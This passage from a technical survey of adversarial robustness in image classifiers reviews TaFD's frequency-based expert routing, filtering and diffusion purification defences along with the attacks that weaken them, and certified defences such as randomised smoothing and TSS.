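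During training, TaFD computes a spectral fingerprint for each attacked image. The fingerprint records how brightness energy and colour energy are each divided among low, middle and high frequencies, along with the hue in each band and the balance between two colour channels. TaFD keeps a running average of the fingerprints for each attack and periodically groups attacks with similar averages into "threat domains". A matching step keeps the domain labels consistent as training continues. The default is six domains, so with seven attacks and no empty domain, only two attacks share one.

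A small convolutional network learns to predict the domain from the attacked image. At several points in the main classifier, TaFD replaces an ordinary convolution with a set of experts, one for each domain. TaFD Fourier-transforms the features at these points and multiplies them by smooth masks, which divide the strength of each frequency among the experts. It passes on only the chosen expert's output and that of an ordinary convolution used for every image. TaFD chooses the expert using the known attack type during training and the small network's prediction at test time.

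Xie and colleagues trained on L-infinity attacks of 8/255, L2 attacks of 0.5 and five colour attacks. These are their results for CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, where ACE is one of the colour attacks:

| Method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | ACE | ReColor | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 16.4% | 30.3% | 8.5% | 22.6% |
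| Average joint training | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 16.7% | 25.6% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 19.8% | 31.9% |

TaFD had the most balanced results. With the L-p and colour groups weighted equally, it scored 29.4%, compared with 22.7% for average joint training, so its lead doesn't come only from the larger number of colour attacks. But TaFD's L-infinity accuracy was only about half of RAMP's, and its union accuracy can't exceed 13.6%. Across three datasets and two architectures, TaFD had the highest average in five of the six settings. The exception was TinyImageNet with ResNet-34, where MNG averaged 14.1% and TaFD 12.2%.

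A second set of experiments used fewer colour attacks but added StAdv warps and GPGD, which searches for perturbations that keep the image close to natural ones. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, the results were:

| Method | L-infinity | L2 | ACE | StAdv | GPGD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 24.0% | 38.6% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 18.9% |
| MNG | 0.3% | 4.4% | 7.1% | 10.5% | 21.2% | 8.7% |
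| Average joint training | 8.4% | 27.1% | 24.2% | 20.5% | 35.3% | 23.1% |
| TaFD | 15.2% | 31.3% | 34.0% | 22.2% | 41.4% | 28.8% |

TaFD had the highest average in all six settings, by 4.3 to 10.7 percentage points, but on warps it beat average joint training by less than two points.

### Attacking the choice of expert

If a defence depends on identifying the attack, an attacker can also try to make it identify the wrong one. Xie and colleagues tested this by optimising perturbations both to cause a wrong label and to make the small network predict the wrong domain, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second goal. As $\lambda$ increased, the domain predictions for L-infinity and ReColor attacks became almost always wrong, but robust accuracy didn't fall below its value at $\lambda=0$ for any of the seven attacks.

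Xie and colleagues suggest that a perturbation becomes less effective when reshaped to reach another expert, and that the goals of reaching an expert and fooling it conflict during optimisation. The second explanation means the test may understate the danger. A stronger attacker would take each expert in turn, search for a perturbation that both reaches and fools it, and keep any that succeeds. Even trying several values of $\lambda$ on each image and keeping the best result could only lower accuracy relative to $\lambda=0$.

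The theorem also doesn't explain why choosing an expert should help. When the perturbation of a typical image is small enough, the choice of expert stays the same, so the whole system has one gradient and the same conflict as any other network. TaFD can avoid the conflict only when a perturbation is large enough to show what kind of attack produced it.

### How much the frequency analysis contributes

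Removing the Fourier transform and masks, while keeping the domain prediction and experts, lowered TaFD's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 31.9% to 29.4%. That version beat average joint training by 3.8 points, so more than half of TaFD's gain over that baseline came without the masks. The masks helped most against L2 attacks, where they raised accuracy from 23.6% to 33.8%, but they slightly reduced L-infinity accuracy. With neither domain prediction nor separate experts, the average was 26.0%.

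Some of the comparisons with earlier methods may reflect training settings more than a basic conflict. MNG's pattern reversed on the other architecture, MobileViT-XS, where it scored 19.1% against L-infinity attacks and 13.9% against ACE. RAMP scored only 3.3% against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34. Jiang and Singh, who introduced RAMP, reported a union accuracy of 44.6%, so their ResNet-18 scored at least that much against an L-infinity attack of the same size, although they trained on fewer kinds of attack.

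The tests also favour a defence that learns to recognise particular attacks, because every attack in them was part of TaFD's training. The results therefore don't show how TaFD handles unfamiliar attacks, which was the main question for perceptual training and the variation penalty. Xie and colleagues strengthened the L-p attacks from 10 steps in training to 100 in testing, but left the colour, warp and GPGD attacks at their training settings. Accuracy against better-optimised versions of those three attacks could be lower.

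The central premise, that L-p attacks are mainly high-frequency and colour attacks low-frequency, is also open to dispute. Maiya and colleagues found that the spectrum of an L-p attack depends on the dataset and on adversarial training. All of TaFD's images, including those from TinyImageNet, were 32 by 32 pixels, so the separation may look different in larger photographs. Xie and colleagues showed that five attacks form distinct clusters in the frequency domain, but they plotted the perturbations alone, whereas a deployed system receives only the perturbed photograph.

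An L-infinity attacker can also use only low frequencies. Such a perturbation could stay within the usual per-pixel limit and still look enough like a colour change that the model sends it to an expert trained mainly on colour attacks. Xie and colleagues showed that L-infinity perturbations can mislead the domain prediction, but they did not test an L-p attack confined to a frequency band.

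## Can filtering, purification or certificates do what training does not?

Some defences try to clean each image before classifying it, without changing how the classifier is trained. Others use certificates, which prove that no perturbation of a certain kind can change the label. So far, neither approach reliably protects against large low-frequency perturbations. Filters let them through, and diffusion purification has looked weaker each time researchers attacked it more carefully. Certificates work for a few such changes, including brightness and blur, but only when the defender specifies the change in advance.

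### Filters

A low-pass filter $H$ turns an attacked image $x+\delta$ into $Hx+H\delta$, so it removes a perturbation above its cutoff but leaves one below the cutoff unchanged.

JPEG compression has a similar weakness. It divides each DCT coefficient of an eight-by-eight block by a step size and rounds the result, with larger steps for finer detail. In the standard table for brightness, the step is 16 for the lowest frequency and 99 for the highest. If an attacker adds a checkerboard that alternates between +4 and −4 brightness steps to a plain grey block, all the checkerboard's coefficients round to zero, so compression removes it. But if the attacker brightens the whole block by 4, the lowest coefficient rises by 32. This is exactly two steps, so rounding preserves the change.

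If an attacker knows about the filter, an ordinary gradient attack on the whole system automatically concentrates on low frequencies. This is because, by the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $H^T\nabla L(Hx)$, which contains only frequencies that the filter passes.

A low-pass filter confines the attacker to fewer dimensions, but this may not help much, judging by Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attacks and the failure of networks trained on low-pass images.

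JPEG's rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so simple gradient attacks fail. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence in the forward pass but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient.

Surviving BPDA doesn't prove robustness either. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested DISCO, a neural network that predicts clean pixel colours from an attacked image. On CIFAR-10, DISCO kept 47% accuracy under BPDA but 0% when they attacked it with gradients computed directly through it.

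### Why noise removes fine perturbations first

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. DiffPure, a widely studied purifier, first adds noise to the input:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as time $t$ increases. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The defender has to choose the time $t^*$ at which to stop adding noise. Stopping too early leaves the perturbation in place, and stopping too late destroys the content of the image.

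A simple linear denoiser shows why frequency matters. Gaussian noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every DCT coefficient, but natural images vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones. If coefficient $k$ has variance $S_k$ across natural images, the best linear denoiser multiplies its deviation from the average by

$$\frac{S_k}{S_k+\sigma^2}$$

At frequencies where the image variance is 100 times the noise variance, the denoiser keeps 99% of the input's deviation from the mean, including 99% of any perturbation, but it keeps only 1% where the image variance is a hundredth of the noise variance. As the defender adds more noise, the noise variance exceeds the image variance first at the highest frequencies. A diffusion model is far more complex than this denoiser and generates fine detail to replace what it removes, but it also depends on the noisy input for the coarse layout.

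Large smooth perturbations also survive because of their size. With the usual noise schedule and $t^*=0.15$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26 relative to the image, or 66 of the 255 brightness steps, which is about 17 times an L-infinity budget of 4/255. But brightening an ImageNet picture by 0.2 changes the lowest coefficient of each colour channel by 44.8, about 170 times the noise in that coefficient. The denoiser may also leave the change in place, since a brighter photograph is still plausible.

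The noise doesn't fully hide small perturbations, though. A perturbation that changes every value by 4/255 has an L2 norm of 6.1, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.26 along any one direction. Someone who knew both the clean and the attacked image could easily tell which one the noise had been added to. Purification works only if the denoiser discards the remaining information about the perturbation, so an attacker can look for a perturbation that the denoiser treats as part of the image.

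Some newer purifiers treat frequencies separately. *MANI-Pure* (2025) adjusts the added noise according to the average strength of each frequency band in the input. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) keeps the purified image's low-frequency phases within a certain range of the input's, because copying them exactly would preserve the perturbation. Large smooth perturbations change the parts of the input that guide these methods, so they may be especially hard to remove.

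### Purification against amplitude and phase attacks

Amerehi and Healy found that purification did better than adversarial training against the amplitude, phase and pixel attacks described earlier. With DiffPure-style purification at $t^*=0.15$, ResNet-50 averaged 66.2% accuracy over five attacks, compared with 39.5% for the adversarially trained version. ViT-B averaged 74.6%, compared with 64.3%.

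Purification also reduced clean accuracy less than adversarial training did. It lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.8% to 70.9%, while the adversarially trained network scored 63.9%. The attacks reduced the accuracy of Swin-B, another transformer, to almost zero, and purification restored it to 77%.

However, the adversarially trained networks faced attacks designed for them, while the attacks used to test purification apparently didn't account for the purifier. Their loss function contains the classifier's output but not the purifier, and the adversarial images were purified only after they had been generated. The setup does mention using a method for computing gradients through the purifier, but the formula and the order of steps indicate that the attacks didn't use it.

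The result shows that purification can remove spectral perturbations when the attacker doesn't know about it, but not how well it would work against an attacker who does.

### Attacks through the purifier

Lee and Kim provide a fairer comparison, although only for L-infinity attacks. They attacked DiffPure on ImageNet with PGD at 4/255, computing gradients through the purifier. To save memory, they used a shortened version of the purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. They also averaged gradients over 20 random purifications, a technique called expectation over transformation.

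With ResNet-50 as the classifier, DiffPure kept 38.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.1% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Amerehi and Healy had used. Purification's lead of 27 percentage points in the earlier test disappeared when the attacker took the purifier into account, although the two tests also used different attacks, which may explain part of the change. DiffPure still had higher clean accuracy, at 71.5%. Lee and Kim's own version, which purifies the image several times with increasing noise, reached 42.2% under attack.

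DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen considerably since its first evaluation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the original figure. The last two rows of the table come from *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), which corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations and used a larger classifier. All the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

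| Attack on DiffPure | Purified copies that must get the right label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, approximate gradients | the one tested | 70.6% |
| PGD, through a shortened purifier | the one tested | 46.8% |
| AutoAttack, exact gradients | most of ten | 39.5% |
| AutoAttack, exact gradients | all ten | 17.2% |

*ADBM* (2024) also attacked DiffPure with full gradients and measured accuracy between 41% and 46%. Adversarially trained networks of the same two sizes scored about 65% to 70% under PGD in Lee and Kim's tests.

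The number of copies matters because purification is random, so the same image may be labelled correctly once and wrongly the next time. If 10% of purifications lead to an error, an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing a single purification underestimates this risk. The defender can reduce the risk by taking a majority vote, but this requires running the purifier many times.

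Evaluating a purifier takes a lot of computation, so it is tempting to use weak tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that used a simpler network to estimate the purifier's gradients. Accuracy was higher under this attack than without it, so the estimated gradients were useless. A later attack succeeded, but it took two data-centre processors two days, even though it was run on 64 correctly classified images and against a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps.

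Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier can reduce its accuracy under attack. In Lee and Kim's experiments, one such CIFAR-10 classifier had 69% accuracy under PGD by itself, 58% with moderate purification and 53% with heavier purification. The purifier's small changes may have made the images less like those the classifier was trained on.

### A low-frequency attack on purifiers

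Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack to exploit the survival of low frequencies. It changes the pixels and then passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attacker optimises the weights separately for every pixel. The attack keeps the LPIPS distance from the original image below 0.05 instead of limiting the norm of the perturbation.

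This attack reduced the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP, another diffusion purifier, to at most 0.4% on ImageNet and 3.1% on CIFAR-10, even when the purifiers used majority voting. The tests used 256 images per dataset. Under norm-limited attacks with exact gradients, DiffPure with majority voting still had 30% to 33% accuracy on ImageNet.

The attack also left an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 0.78% accuracy, or two of 256 images classified correctly. Kassis and colleagues don't make clear whether the purifier was also in use during that test. If it wasn't, the result is direct evidence that L-p training can fail almost completely against smooth perturbations that are hard to see.

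The experiment doesn't show that frequency alone is responsible. The smoothing filters can also blur parts of the photograph, which removes fine detail and so changes high frequencies. The attack also has no L-p budget, so its success may come partly from larger changes. An attack computed through the purifier and masked to each of several frequency bands in turn, at equal L2 size, would separate these explanations.

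Another kind of purifier has done much better in early tests. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, adjust the image gradually to make it more natural according to a diffusion model. At each step, they add different amounts of noise to the current image and denoise each copy. A heavily noised copy gives a coarse version $u_c$ that should contain less of the attack, and a lightly noised one gives a detailed version $u_f$. They move the image towards

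$$u_c+\gamma(u_f-u_c)$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much detail to restore. They reran the low-frequency attack on 64 CIFAR-10 images. A DiffPure-type purifier scored 0%, compared with 90% for their method and 85% for AAOpt, an earlier method that also optimises the image.

But both successful methods included a model of adversarial perturbations that had learned from generated attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas don't report a low-frequency test of the version without this model. That version kept 88% accuracy under L-infinity PGD but only 69% under L2 PGD. Adding a penalty that made the denoised copies agree raised the L2 figure to 89%.

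Independent attacks on these methods are important because similar claims have failed before. The purifier MimicDiffusion was originally reported to have about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. When Kassis and colleagues included gradients that the original test had left out, accuracy fell to about 26% with majority voting. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that omitting gradients inflates results for methods like theirs, but their main PGD tests use an approximation. They also ran one stricter AutoAttack test through the full procedure on 128 images. The version with the attack model had 87.5% accuracy, and the version without it had 71.1%.

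### What randomised smoothing can prove

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image, comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common label has probability at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This covers every frequency band within the radius, which is a guarantee that adversarial training doesn't give.

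The certified radius is far too small for most structured perturbations. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can only be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which limits $R$ to about $3.8\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.5$, which is half the range from black to white, the radius is at most 1.9. For an ImageNet picture, this covers brightening every pixel by only one of the 255 steps. Shifting every pixel by 0.2 has an L2 norm of 77.6, and certifying against it would need noise with $\sigma$ of at least 20, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

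Researchers have used diffusion models to denoise noisy copies of an image before classifying them. Kassis and colleagues note that the resulting guarantees still hold only for small L2 perturbations and require thousands of noisy samples per image.

### Certificates for brightness, blur and rotation

A defender who knows the form of the perturbation can randomise its parameters instead of the pixels. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, do this for transformations such as brightness changes. They apply random brightness shifts to copies of the image, classify each copy and return the most common label.

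This works because two brightness shifts in a row add up to one shift. If an attacker brightens the image by $b$, the average random shift moves by $b$. The formula for $R$ therefore applies to the single number $b$, however many pixels the image has. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, the defence can certify any shift of up to 0.4 when the leading label has a probability above 84%. A shift of 0.4 has an L2 norm of 155 on an ImageNet picture.

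Gaussian blurs combine in a similar way, but rotations don't, because each one estimates new pixel values between the old ones. For rotations, TSS tests many angles and bounds how much the image can change between them.

The next table gives results for 500 ImageNet images. The last column shows the accuracy of an undefended network under attacks that search for harmful parameters.

| Transformation | Range | Certified accuracy | Undefended, attacked |
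|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | radius up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness, contrast and blur, the certificates guarantee much higher accuracy than the undefended network achieved under attack. Certifying brightness lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 74.4% for the undefended network to 72.2%. With rotation, clean accuracy fell to 46.2%, and the defended network did no better under the actual attacks than the undefended one. Certifying a single ImageNet image usually took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

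Later methods cover more transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies defocus blur, zoom blur, rotational blur and pixelation, but with lower certified accuracy than for simpler transformations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) covers combinations of blur, translation and gamma correction, a nonlinear change in brightness.

These certificates still require the defender to choose which transformation to defend against, and TSS also trains its classifiers on randomly transformed images. A certificate for uniform brightness changes doesn't cover uneven fog or a tint that changes the colour channels by different amounts. It doesn't fully cover real brightening either, because TSS leaves out the clipping that occurs when pixels reach pure white.

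An attacker can also add a small pixel perturbation to a certified transformation. TSS can certify some of these combinations, but only if the perturbation is tiny, with an L2 norm of at most 0.05. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 26.6% for rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 20% and a perturbation within that limit.

The benefit was modest outside the certified transformations. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on blur, brightness, contrast and translation against random corruptions at the highest severity. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.4% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 18.3% to 21.9% on ImageNet-C, where AugMix reached 25.7%.

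The same reasoning could in principle certify a whole frequency band if the defender added noise only to that band's coefficients, because the sum of two perturbations in a band is also in that band. For example, the lowest 64 coefficients in each colour channel of an ImageNet picture make up 192 dimensions. Certifying a radius of 12.2, the size of a uniform shift of 8/255, with 84% agreement would require noise with a standard deviation of 12.2 in each of these coefficients. This noise would typically change each pixel value by 0.44, compared with 12.2 if it covered every frequency.

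That is still a severe disturbance in the part of the spectrum where ImageNet classifiers get much of their information. The defender could use less noise if the classifier gave more of the noisy copies the same label. At the limit of 3.8 standard deviations, the typical change would be about 0.11, but the classifier would have to give virtually every copy the same label.
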